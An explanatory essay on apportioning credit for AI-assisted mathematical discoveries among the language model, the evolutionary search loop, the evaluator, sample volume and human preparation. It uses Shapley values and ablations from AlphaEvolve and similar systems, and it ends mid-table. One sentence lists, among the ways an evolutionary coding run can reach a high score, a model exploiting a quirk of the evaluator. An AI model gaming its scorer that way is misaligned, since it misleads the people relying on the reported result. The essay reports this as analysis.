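# How much credit for AI discoveries belongs to the language model, and how much to the search, checking and human work around it

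## The parts of an AI discovery system and the dispute over credit

An AI discovery system is a set of programs, including a language model, that searches for new results in mathematics, computer science or engineering. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for better algorithms and mathematical constructions by having language models rewrite computer code. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, looks for proofs that a computer can check. In both systems, other software selects the model's input text, tests its outputs and keeps the better ones. People choose the problem beforehand and put it into a form the software can handle.

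The question of credit became pressing in 2026, when AI began to solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. In *AI versus mathematics?*, an account of that summer published by Plus Maths in October 2026, Marianne Freiberger dates the change to mid-May and lists the questions that mathematicians immediately raised, including "Did AI really solve these problems on its own?"

Five things contribute to an AI discovery: the language model, the search loop that prompts the model for candidates and builds on the good ones, the evaluator or verifier that checks candidates, the number of attempts, and human preparation. Researchers call all the software around the model the scaffold, or sometimes the harness.

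Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes a language model in the strict sense as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Its developer sets the numbers inside it, the weights, by training it on a very large body of text. To produce a sentence, other software has to pick a token, add it to the sequence and run the function again. Shanahan points out that the function does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chat application, and that people confusingly call the larger system a "language model" too. Some of the disagreement about credit comes from this double use. The question of credit is answerable only if "language model" has the narrow sense of the weights and the text they produce in answer to a prompt.

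### Packing 26 circles into a square

A small geometry problem shows all five contributors at work. The task is to place 26 circles of any sizes inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Suppose circle *i* has its centre *c*ᵢ at (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and has radius *r*ᵢ. The packing is valid if

- *r*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ 1 − *r*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ ≤ 1 − *r*ᵢ for every circle, so that each one lies inside the square;
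- the distance between *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ is at least *r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ for every pair, so that circles may touch but not overlap.

*Escher-Loop* (2026), a paper on a system that evolves code, defines the task's score as the sum *r*₁ + … + *r*₂₆.

A simple solution already does fairly well. Twenty-five equal circles in a five-by-five grid have radius 0.1 each, for a total of 2.5. A 26th circle with a radius of up to about 0.041 fits into a gap between four of them, which brings the total to 2.541. With a radius of 0.05 it would overlap its neighbours, because its centre is 0.141 from theirs and the distance would have to be at least 0.15. The best published total before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system, reported 2.635.

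A person starts the process by supplying a description of the problem, a first program (which can be very crude) and the code that will score each attempt. The system then repeats the same round many times:

1. The software draws an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt together with their scores.
2. The model writes a changed version of the program.
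3. A computer runs the new program, which outputs 26 centres and 26 radii.
4. A short script checks the two rules and adds up the radii.
5. The program and its score go into the database, and the better programs turn up in later prompts.

The model writes a program to find the circles' positions, so it does not have to supply them itself. That program may run a long numerical search, often with optimization routines that people wrote years earlier. The best program in *Escher-Loop* starts from staggered rows of 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5 circles, tries further arrangements, and reaches a score of 2.6352.

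The number of rounds needed varies enormously between systems. Novikov and colleagues say that thousands of samples from the model suffice for AlphaEvolve, whereas its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. Volume alone can make a rare success likely. If one program in a thousand were good enough and the attempts were independent, 3,000 attempts would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. In a real loop the attempts are not independent, since later ones build on earlier ones. The volume is only useful because the script can pick out the good program, which somebody would otherwise have to find by reading through all 3,000.

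Human preparation is the easiest contributor to overlook, because most of it happens before the run begins. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) prints the default circle-packing prompt of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The prompt gives the best known total, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends particular routines from a standard Python library. With these hints, all three runs of ShinkaEvolve reached the total that its developers had published. With a prompt that contained hardly any expert knowledge, and everything else unchanged, only one run out of three reached it. Six runs is very little data, but the hints plainly could matter.

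Accounts of how long the preparation takes differ a good deal. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's public announcement, reports that most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems took "a matter of hours" to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. Both accounts are believable, since many scientific problems don't come with their rules already written down, as circle packing does.

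### Scores, verdicts and formal proofs

An evaluator is a program that gives each candidate a score. A verifier accepts a candidate as correct or rejects it. The circle-packing script does both, since it rejects overlapping circles and then adds up the radii. The search can use scores to favor a candidate that reaches 2.60 over one that reaches 2.55, but with only verdicts it has no way to measure improvement until a candidate passes.

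The script verifies that a packing is valid and has a certain total. This is enough to confirm a new record, but it does not prove that no better packing exists.

No such script is available for most mathematics. A theorem about all prime numbers covers infinitely many cases, so it needs a proof, and running a program on examples is not enough. Mathematicians normally write proofs for one another and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. In a formal proof, every step is written out and follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a rule that a computer can apply. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, together with a program that checks them. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the largest recent example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude, announced a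 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The announcement was four pages long, and the formal proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

A checker can process a file of that length, and if it accepts the file, the formal statement follows from the axioms. It would accept the same file whether a person, a model or a blind search had produced it.

### Three claims in one headline

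In May 2025 Scientific American reprinted a Nature news article on AlphaEvolve under the title *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. The system the article describes is more complicated than a chatbot. A user enters a question, criteria for judging answers and a suggested solution. The model then proposes hundreds or thousands of modifications, and an evaluator sorts them.

"The model discovered this" usually combines three claims:

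- The result is new and correct.
- The model caused it, meaning that the same system with a much weaker model, or with none, would not have found it.
- The model generalizes beyond its training data.

The claim about generalization needs two more terms. A task is in-distribution for a model if it is the same kind of task as those in the training data, and out-of-distribution if it differs in kind. Packing 27 circles is in-distribution for a model trained on many programs for packing 26, even if nobody has published a good answer for 27. A problem that none of the methods in the training data can solve would be out-of-distribution. There is no agreed measure of "kind", so many real cases fall between the two.

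A new and correct result does not show that the language model caused it. AlphaEvolve's packing of 32 circles in a square was new and correct when it came out, with radii totaling 2.93794. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote several of AlphaEvolve's problems, including this one, as plain systems of inequalities and gave them to two general-purpose optimization solvers, without a language model. They obtained a total of 2.93957. Some of these researchers work for FICO, which sells one of the solvers, but they checked their solutions with AlphaEvolve's own validation code, so the commercial interest hardly affects the number. A language model was evidently not necessary for finding a packing at least as good as AlphaEvolve's. It may still have been necessary within AlphaEvolve, where no other component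 wrote the programs. Anyone who claims that the model caused the result should specify whether they mean it was necessary for finding such a packing at all or only within AlphaEvolve.

A new result does not establish generalization, even where the model was indispensable. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways a run can reach a high score: the model may have produced a new algorithmic structure, adjusted the constants in an existing program, recombined ideas from its training, or exploited a quirk of the evaluator. The final score does not show which of these happened, and only a new structure would be much evidence of generalization.

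Mossel (2026) points out in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that developers of the major commercial models do not release their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for a supposedly new idea, which might already appear there in different wording or another language. Mossel concludes that outsiders cannot currently tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or retrieved it. This seems too strong for numerical records. Gideoni and colleagues note that the training data of the Gemini 2.5 models they used ended in January 2025, some months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared, so those models cannot have memorized the new bounds. But they could certainly have memorized the optimization methods that lead to those bounds, so Mossel's objection still applies to methods.

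### Two views of the same system

One view credits discoveries to the search, checking and human work around the model, which only proposes variations. Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and their co-authors, who used AlphaEvolve, describe its design in almost these terms in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They compare the process to natural selection, with the model introducing variation by "mutating" the better programs and the evaluator, which the user typically provides, acting as the fitness function. Without the evaluator, the system cannot tell an improvement from a mistake, so the method does not apply to problems for which people cannot write one. For this reason, the Oxford mathematician Simon Frieder told Nature that AlphaEvolve would probably serve only a "narrow slice" of tasks.

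In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, regards AI as a tool. Guo would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and credit the human input that was indispensable, such as choosing the problem or finding a decisive reformulation. The rule is meant for judging human work, so it doesn't address how to divide credit for the subtracted part between the model and the loop. The comparison with natural selection is also incomplete, because biological mutations are blind, and blind changes to a computer program nearly always break it. A model that changes a program and often leaves it working, sometimes better than before, contributes more than blind variation.

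On the opposing view, the whole system is how the model's ability gets used, as people use paper and computers. A mathematician still gets credit for a theorem if the calculation filled a notebook or a colleague caught an error in the draft. The essay *More-than-human science* argues that humans have never really done science alone, and have long relied on microscopes, telescopes and standardized rulers. The essay is about the place of humans in science, so applying its argument to models is a further step. Shanahan's definition gives that step some support, because a bare model does nothing without surrounding software and so could not discover anything entirely alone. The physicist Mario Krenn, who leads the Artificial Scientist Lab at a Max Planck institute, told Nature that AlphaEvolve was probably "the first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose LLMs".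 The analogy with paper is weakest for the evaluator, which, unlike paper, sorts through thousands of drafts and returns the best ones.

Much of this can be tested. If a far weaker model in the same scaffold does about as well, the system around the model deserves most of the credit. If the results get much worse, the original model was doing something the loop could not replace. Researchers can also keep the model and the evaluator but replace the loop with simple sampling of many programs at the same cost. Gideoni and colleagues found that this often matched ShinkaEvolve, which suggests that the loop deserves less credit and the model, if anything, more. Testing generalization requires problems unlike anything in the training data, and outsiders can only be sure which problems qualify if the developer lets them search that data.

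## How to divide credit between parts that depend on each other

The usual way to measure what a part contributes is to take it out and see how far the score falls. The size of the fall is the part's marginal contribution. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, define it for part *i* of a system *H* as

Δᵢ = Φ(*H*) − Φ(*H*₋ᵢ),

where Φ is the score on a fixed set of tasks and *H*₋ᵢ is the same system without part *i*, or with a neutral substitute in its place.

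Researchers often have to replace a part instead of simply removing it. A discovery system with no language model produces no candidates, so researchers substitute a weaker model. Even a paragraph of advice in a prompt needs a substitute, because deleting it also shortens the prompt. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) reports a test that used such a substitute, with AI agents that handle simulated retail customer service. Some runs received a plan written for the task, while others received the same number of words from the shop's policy, in shuffled order. Over 265 matched comparisons, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The interval is wide, but the extra length of the prompt cannot explain the gain.

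### An invented example

Suppose that a strong and a weak model each attempt the same 100 problems, with and without a search loop. These figures are invented:

| | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0% | 20% |
| Strong model | 10% | 80% |

Removing the loop from the full system lowers its score by 70 points, and replacing the strong model with the weak one lowers it by 60. One person could therefore credit the loop with 70 of the 80 points, and another could credit the model with 60. Both subtractions are correct, but the two figures add up to 130.

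The excess comes from problems that needed both parts. The full system solved 80 problems and the strong model alone solved 10, so at least 70 of the 80 needed the loop. The weak model with the loop solved 20, so at least 60 needed the strong model. Those two figures add up to 130, but only 80 problems were solved, so at least 50 needed both and are counted in each subtraction.

Adding each part separately to the bare system gives the opposite error. The strong model adds 10 points and the loop adds 20, which leaves 50 points of the combined gain credited to neither.

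### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value in a cooperative game as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are the parts of the system. Each part's share is the average amount it raises the score when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts.

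With two parts there are two orders:

- If the model comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 10, and the loop then raises it from 10 to 80.
- If the loop comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 20, and the strong model then raises it from 20 to 80.

The model's Shapley value is (10 + 60)/2 = 35 points, and the loop's is (70 + 20)/2 = 45. They add up to 80. For a set *N* of *n* parts, with *v*(*S*) as the score of the system that contains only the parts in *S*, the general formula is

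φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out part *i*. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

Shapley proved that only his rule satisfies all three of these conditions. Symmetry means parts with interchangeable roles get equal credit. Efficiency means the shares add up to the total and a part that never changes the score gets nothing. Additivity means a part's credit for two tasks together is the sum of its credit for each.

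These conditions are reasonable, but they divide the joint points by convention. In the example, the model gets the 10 points it earns alone plus half of the 50 joint points, and the loop gets its own 20 plus the other half. Nothing about the system makes half the right fraction. A laboratory that had run its loop for years and then installed a better model could fairly say that the new model added 60 points, its own 10 plus all 50 joint points.

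Shapley's paper also has an example with gloves, which are useless except in pairs. A pair sells for a dollar. If one person owns a left glove and another owns a right one, each person's value is 50 cents. If a third person joins with a second right glove, the value of the left glove's owner rises to 67 cents and that of each right glove's owner falls to 17. By the same reasoning, a model deserves less credit for a discovery if a rival model could have done its job, even though the run itself is the same.

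### The choice of substitute

Shapley values also depend on what takes the place of the missing part. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that a medium model solves 5% of the problems alone and 60% with the loop. Suppose also that the loop could give way to independent sampling, in which the model makes the same number of attempts but never sees its earlier ones, and that this gives 5% with the weak model and 50% with the strong one. The full system still scores 80% throughout:

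| In place of the strong model | In place of the loop | Points to divide | Model | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | A single attempt | 80 | 35 | 45 |
| No model | A single attempt | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Medium model | A single attempt | 75 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Weak model | Independent sampling | 75 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

The model's share ranges from 17% to 70% depending on the substitute, so a percentage of credit means very little unless the substitute is stated. None of the rows is wrong, because the right substitute depends on the question. The medium model is the right one for finding out whether the latest model was worth waiting for, and independent sampling is right for finding out whether building on earlier attempts helped.

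Real systems show the same dependence between parts. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It divided the work into four jobs (reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing queries and giving the answer) and tested all 16 ways of assigning them to versions of each model from before and after training for this work. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, training raised accuracy on one set of questions by 31.6 points. Using the trained version only for reasoning raised accuracy by 0.1 points, but the Shapley value of reasoning was 10.3 points, because trained reasoning helped a great deal when the trained version also decided whether to search again.

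In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) calculated Shapley values for five parts of a scaffold by testing all 32 combinations with an 8-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several documents. Tool use had a value of 0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1, and planning had a value of −0.029, so on average the planning instructions lowered the score. Liu credits tool use with 70% of the total, but that total counts negative values as positive. With the minus signs kept, the five values sum to 0.164, so tool use contributed more than the entire net gain. The results also changed with the model. Adding a self-evaluation prompt to tool use lowered the score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter model but raised it by 0.072 with a 70-billion-parameter model.

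The drawback is that the number of configurations to test doubles with each added part, so five parts need 32 and ten need 1,024. AlphaEvolve's developers, whose runs take a lot of computing, changed its parts one at a time. The extra effort can be worthwhile, though. *SkillShapley* (2026) ranks the steps in written instructions for agents by Shapley value and by the loss from removing each step alone. On all three tasks where Shapley values were computed exactly, deleting the top-ranked steps hurt performance most when the ranking came from those values.

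### A Battleship player that rarely calls a model

Jung and Son wanted to know how much work remains for a language model after ordinary software has done all it can. They used a version of the game Battleship in which the agent has 40 shots to find 14 ship squares on an 8-by-8 grid, may ask up to 15 questions, and receives unreliable information. They built the scaffold in layers:

1. Belief tracking estimates how likely each square is to hold a ship, and the agent fires at the likeliest one.
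2. Planning compares possible shots and questions by how much each should narrow down the ships' positions.
3. Reflection changes the strategy, by fixed rules, when the agent's predictions have been poor for several turns.
4. Model revision lets a small language model choose the change of strategy instead.

Each version played 54 games, as did several models that chose every move with none of these layers.

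| System | Turns that call a model | Games won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 0% | 27 | 50.0% |
| + planning | 0% | 40 | 74.1% |
| + reflection | 0% | 30 | 55.6% |
| + model revision | 4.3% | 29 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 nano without the layers | 100% | 16 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 mini without the layers | 100% | 42 | 77.8% |

Planning added 13 wins without help from a language model. The paper mistakenly describes the 95% intervals around the two win rates as non-overlapping, but one ends at 62.9% and the other begins at 61.1%. Even so, if the games were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

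The fall from 40 wins to 30 is harder to interpret because the version with reflection also used a different rule for asking questions, and asked about 8 per game instead of 12. With reflection switched off, that version won 31 games, so most of the loss probably came from the new rule.

Adding the language model last led to one fewer win in 54 games. Jung and Son call its role "residual", which is accurate for this design. Their formula removes parts from a complete system, but the experiment adds them in a single order, so the model gets credit only for what it adds to the other layers. The model was also small and ran on a local machine. GPT-5 mini alone won more games than any version of the scaffold. The experiment shows that good play at Battleship does not require a language model once people have programmed a planner. It provides little evidence about how much a strong model can do,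 and Jung and Son warn against concluding that language models are unhelpful in general.

A capable model and a good planner can nearly substitute for each other here, so measuring each part's contribution by removing it gives both too little credit. Suppose GPT-5 mini and the planner together won 80% of games, a combination the study did not include. Removing the model would lower the win rate by about 6 points, and removing the planner would lower it by about 2. Someone who looked only at those losses might conclude that neither part mattered much, even though either could win about three-quarters of the games without the other.

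The job the scaffold gives the model also matters. Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model than the one in the fourth layer, won no games by itself and had an F1 score of 0.353 (F1 is higher when a player hits more ship squares with fewer misses). In the earlier study that introduced this form of Battleship, the same model reached 0.764 inside a scaffold in which language models wrote the candidate questions as short programs. The two studies used different boards, so the comparison is rough, but the boards alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

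### GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds

In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, GPT-5.4, in three scaffolds without further training. The task was to find the documents needed to answer difficult questions. The scaffolds were a minimal search loop, the scaffold of an earlier search agent called Context-1, and the new Harness-1 scaffold, which keeps lists of candidate documents, records what the agent has checked and removes duplicates.

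| Scaffold | Relevant documents in the final selection | Answer documents in the final selection |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal loop | 51.1% | 61.2% |
| Context-1 | 80.7% | 82.1% |
| Harness-1 | 84.9% | 87.6% |

Changing the scaffold changed the share of relevant documents by 34 points, of which 30 came from replacing the minimal loop with Context-1. The same paper ran four leading models, including GPT-5.4, in the Context-1 scaffold. Their averages over eight sets of questions ranged from about 65% to 76%, a spread of only 12 points.

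The scaffolds include a deliberately bare one, whereas all four models are strong, so we can't conclude that scaffolds matter three times as much as models. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a genetics paper first published in 1974, explains the general problem. The share of variation that statisticians attribute to genes depends on the environments in the population they sampled, and the share they attribute to environment depends on the genes. In the invented example, all the differences between laboratories' scores would come from the models if every laboratory used the loop, and from the loop if every laboratory had the strong model. Researchers can reduce the problem by varying model and scaffold independently on the same tasks, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does, but their answer still depends on which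 models and scaffolds they include.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the Harness-1 scaffold with their own model, which they had trained to work inside it. On 100 questions, they disabled seven of the scaffold's mechanisms one at a time and then all together. The separate losses in answer documents add up to about 33% of the full system's score, but disabling everything lowered the score by only 6.4%. Disabling just the labels that rank documents by importance lowered it by 7.9%, more than disabling everything did. For relevant documents, the separate changes add up to a loss of about 3%, while the joint loss was 12.2%. Some of this is noise, since there were only 100 questions, but adding up the single removals could not give a sensible division of credit.

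The paper goes too far in presenting the joint test as its cleanest evidence that the gains come from the scaffold and not from the underlying model. Without the mechanisms, the agent still found 51.3% of the relevant documents, compared with 58.4% with them. The bare scaffold was also not a neutral substitute, because the model had learned to rely on the mechanisms and removing them put it in an unfamiliar situation.

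### When the question has no unique answer

If parts do not interact, each adds the same amount whatever order they are added in, so there is only one sensible way to divide the credit. Some systems come close to having no interactions. In Liu's main experiment, adding up a fixed effect for each part accounts for 92% of the variation between the 32 combinations.

Lewontin argues that when causes interact, credit for a single event cannot be divided between them. When two men both lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their shares by counting bricks. When one man lays every brick and the other only prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar tells us nothing about who contributed more. The same applies to the 50 problems in the invented example that needed both the strong model and the loop. Without either part, each of these problems would go unsolved, so there is no fact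 about which part did more. Shapley values can still summarize how a system performs over many problems, but saying that the model deserves 44% of the credit for one theorem has no clear meaning.

How to divide the credit also depends on which outcome people value. In the customer-service experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested a final check as well as the written plans. The check rejected 83 of 137 wrong results, but also 16 of 92 correct ones. It ran after the agent had finished, so it could not make any task succeed. The plans were worth more than the check unless accepting a wrong result did serious harm. The check would also be worth more to a laboratory that mainly fears announcing a false proof.

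When people ask what was responsible for a result, they may mean what was necessary, what was sufficient, or what made the difference in that case. In circle packing, these can be different parts. The scoring script is necessary to the search loop. For 32 circles, general-purpose solvers were sufficient to beat AlphaEvolve's total when given the problem as inequalities. The expert hints in ShinkaEvolve's prompt were neither necessary, since one run succeeded almost without them, nor sufficient, since hints do nothing without a model to read them. But they may well have made the difference in one or two of the runs that had them.

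Finding out what made the difference in a particular run requires repeating it with one part changed and everything else the same. Jung and Son could do this with Battleship. In one game, the agent won with reflection on, but used all 40 shots and lost with it off. Over all 54 games, however, the agent won one fewer with reflection on than with it off.

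## Removing and replacing parts: what the AlphaEvolve tests show

In 2025, AlphaEvolve's developers published a small set of ablations, which are tests that remove or weaken one part of a system. Mathematicians who later used AlphaEvolve compared how it ran with a cheap language model and with an expensive one, and the developers of a similar open-source system tested theirs with six models. The results depend a good deal on what the scaffold leaves for the model to do.

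### One round of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve works in rounds like those in the circle-packing example, with some refinements:

- Special comments in the user's first program mark the blocks that the model may change, and everything outside them stays fixed.
- The prompt can include background such as equations or research papers. A language model can write some of the instructions too, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database.
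- The model replies with edits to one earlier program, the parent. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent and gives the code that should replace it.
- The evaluator runs the new program on easy tests, and goes on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
- The database holds several populations that evolve separately and keeps programs of different kinds, so that an early success does not crowd out everything else.

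In the experiments Novikov and colleagues published, two models wrote the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast, which allowed more attempts, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ideas.

The model's edits, usually called mutations, can rewrite most of a program. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) measured the edits in their own open-source system of the same type, using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. On the problem of packing 32 circles into a square, 93% of the edits covered at least 80% of the parent program. When the system prompted the model to refine a program chosen for its high score, 28% of the 1,663 new versions scored higher than their parents. The model improved 74% of the weakest quarter of parents but only 13% of the strongest quarter. These counts don't show how often a rewrite contained a new idea, since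 a model can rewrite most of a program and keep the same method.

### Search mode

With the time and computation that one call to a language model takes, an ordinary search that makes small random changes can test an enormous number of graphs or packings, so a model that proposed constructions one at a time would struggle to keep up. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes AlphaEvolve's usual solution, called search mode. The model writes a search heuristic, a program that looks for good constructions by trial and error. The evaluator runs the heuristic for a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, and scores it by the best construction it finds. One call to the model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of candidates.

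Each heuristic starts from the best construction so far and has to improve on it. Heuristics that search broadly tend to score well early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to score well later. The final record often comes from a chain of these heuristics. The last one gets credit for the record, though it may be useless from a random start.

In search mode, the number of model calls is a poor measure of how much searching was done. A thousand heuristics running for 1,000 seconds each use about 278 hours of processor time, and almost all the candidates come from numerical routines rather than the model. The model deserves credit for designing a search that worked, which is different from working out the construction itself. To find out how much the design mattered, researchers would have to give a standard optimizer the same starting points and processor time. The comparison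 with general-purpose solvers, which beat AlphaEvolve's total for 32 circles, comes close to this test.

AlphaEvolve also has a "generalizer mode", in which the program has to solve a problem for every size *n* and the evaluator tests it on many sizes. Trial and error at one size is of limited use because the program needs to capture a pattern. One experiment looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime and arithmetic wraps around at the edges. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This improved only the smaller terms of the best published bound. But people could read the program, Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved that the construction works, and AlphaProof translated the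 proof into Lean. The model wrote the program that is itself the discovery, so it has a much stronger claim to credit here than in search mode.

It is still unclear how much of that discovery was new. After trivial changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction was identical to a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the grid. The mathematicians had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing the published construction. They took the result as a good example of the system finding deep structure, but the paper could have been in the model's training data.

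### The white paper's ablations

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks. One was to find ways of multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had raised the best known number from 592 to 593. The researchers compared the full system with five reduced versions:

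| Version | What changed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model always received the first program, never a later one | Both |
| No context | The prompt contained no background on the problem | Both |
| No evolution of instructions | The model could not rewrite the instructions in its own prompts | Matrices |
| No full-file editing | The model could change only the loss function, which measures a candidate's error | Matrices |
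| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture of two | Matrices |

Novikov and colleagues conclude that every component brought a significant improvement. They show the effect of removing or replacing components only as curves. The vertical axis is a score averaged over several targets, so a drop can't be converted into a number of extra multiplications or missing spheres. The horizontal axis shows the fraction of a computing budget, with no figure for the total in calls or dollars. The curves are reasonable evidence that each component helps, but they don't show how much in concrete units.

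Averages are also a poor guide to whether a system can set a record, because a record needs one exceptional run and each curve averages three runs over many targets. A reduced version with a lower average might still have found the famous method for multiplying 4×4 matrices, and the full system might find it only occasionally. Best and average results did differ in the *CODEEVOLVE* ablations, where the full system produced the best single result on all nine problems but the best average on only seven.

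The test with a small model measures the benefit of using a better model. None of the tests measures the benefit of having a language model, because all six versions include one that writes competent code. No version replaces it with the handwritten mutation rules of older evolutionary programs, or uses the whole budget to run the first program, which people wrote. The researchers did not report a small-model version for kissing numbers.

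The "no evolution" version is a weak baseline because the model has to start from a crude program every time. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with sampling at equal cost, which is a harder baseline for an evolutionary loop to beat. Each version in the AlphaEvolve tests differs from the full system in only one respect, so the tests can't show whether evolution helps a small model more than a large one.

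### FunSearch and the choice of model

FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, gives a different picture of how much the model matters. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). The eight-dimensional version of the problem uses the 6,561 strings of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these strings in which no three lie on a line, meaning that no three different strings have digits that add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, larger than any previously known.

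People wrote most of the program that built it. Their skeleton started with an empty set and kept adding the highest-priority string that did not break the rule. The model wrote only the function that assigned the priorities. A run used on the order of a million samples from Codey, a fast Google model for writing code. The researchers chose speed over quality, and observed that their results were "not too sensitive to the exact choice of LLM", as long as its training had included enough code. AlphaEvolve's developers later wrote that FunSearch did not benefit from larger models.

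By contrast, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with better models. These two differences might be related, because a large enough sample budget can make the choice of model look unimportant. Suppose, using invented rates, that each attempt is independent and that a weak model produces the winning program once in 100,000 attempts and a strong one once in 10,000. With a million attempts, both models succeed with a probability above 99.99%, so switching between them makes no visible difference. With 3,000 attempts, the weak model succeeds about 3% of the time and the strong one about 26%.

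The size of the task probably also matters. FunSearch's model wrote 10 to 20 lines inside a fixed skeleton, which leaves little room for a more capable model to do better. AlphaEvolve's models can change hundreds of lines, and they receive much more information about the problem and earlier attempts. Because so much changed between the two systems, better language models can't account for the entire drop from millions of samples to thousands. Running AlphaEvolve's models inside FunSearch's scaffold would separate the effect of the models from that of the other changes.

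### A cheap model and an expensive one

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner made a more direct comparison in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by running AlphaEvolve with two models whose prices differed by a factor of about 15 for input and 30 for output. Their main test was an autocorrelation problem, in which the aim is to find a non-negative function *f* that makes the ratio

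max₍₋₁/₂ ≤ *t* ≤ ₁/₂₎ ∫ *f*(*t* − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* / ( ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x* )²

as small as possible, where the integral in the denominator runs from −1/4 to 1/4. The best published value was 1.50992.

The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, over 50 and 20 runs respectively, but it was still the cheapest way to beat the published value, at a total of a few dollars in model fees. If the calls were of similar length, its fees would be 7% to 13% of the expensive model's. Processor time reduces the saving because each call leads to an evaluation with a fixed time limit, so twice as many calls require about twice as much computing.

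On the autocorrelation problem, the cheap model needed twice as many attempts as the expensive one, which the loop could easily supply. The loop could not make up the difference on Nikodym sets, where the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The mathematicians suggest that better models matter more on problems that need deeper insight. Another possible reason is that they used search mode for the autocorrelation problem and generalizer mode for Nikodym sets. In search mode, a mediocre heuristic can still reach a good answer through a long numerical search. Generalizer mode looks for a formula that works for all sizes, which depends more on the idea behind the program. Because the problem and the mode changed together, the comparison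 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. The cheaper models' ideas were generally worse but more varied. A model's value to a search loop therefore depends on the variety of its suggestions as well as their average quality, and removing the weaker of two models can lower the score.

### CodeEvolve with several models

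Assumpção and colleagues tested models on packing 32 circles into a square so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. They kept their scaffold, CodeEvolve, fixed and changed the model. They also ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in two other open-source scaffolds, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and ran each combination of model and scaffold three times. AlphaEvolve's sum on this task was 2.93794.

| Scaffold | Model | Average total | Best total |
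|---|---|---|---|
| CodeEvolve | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.93856 | 2.93957 |
| CodeEvolve | o4-mini | 2.93767 | 2.93957 |
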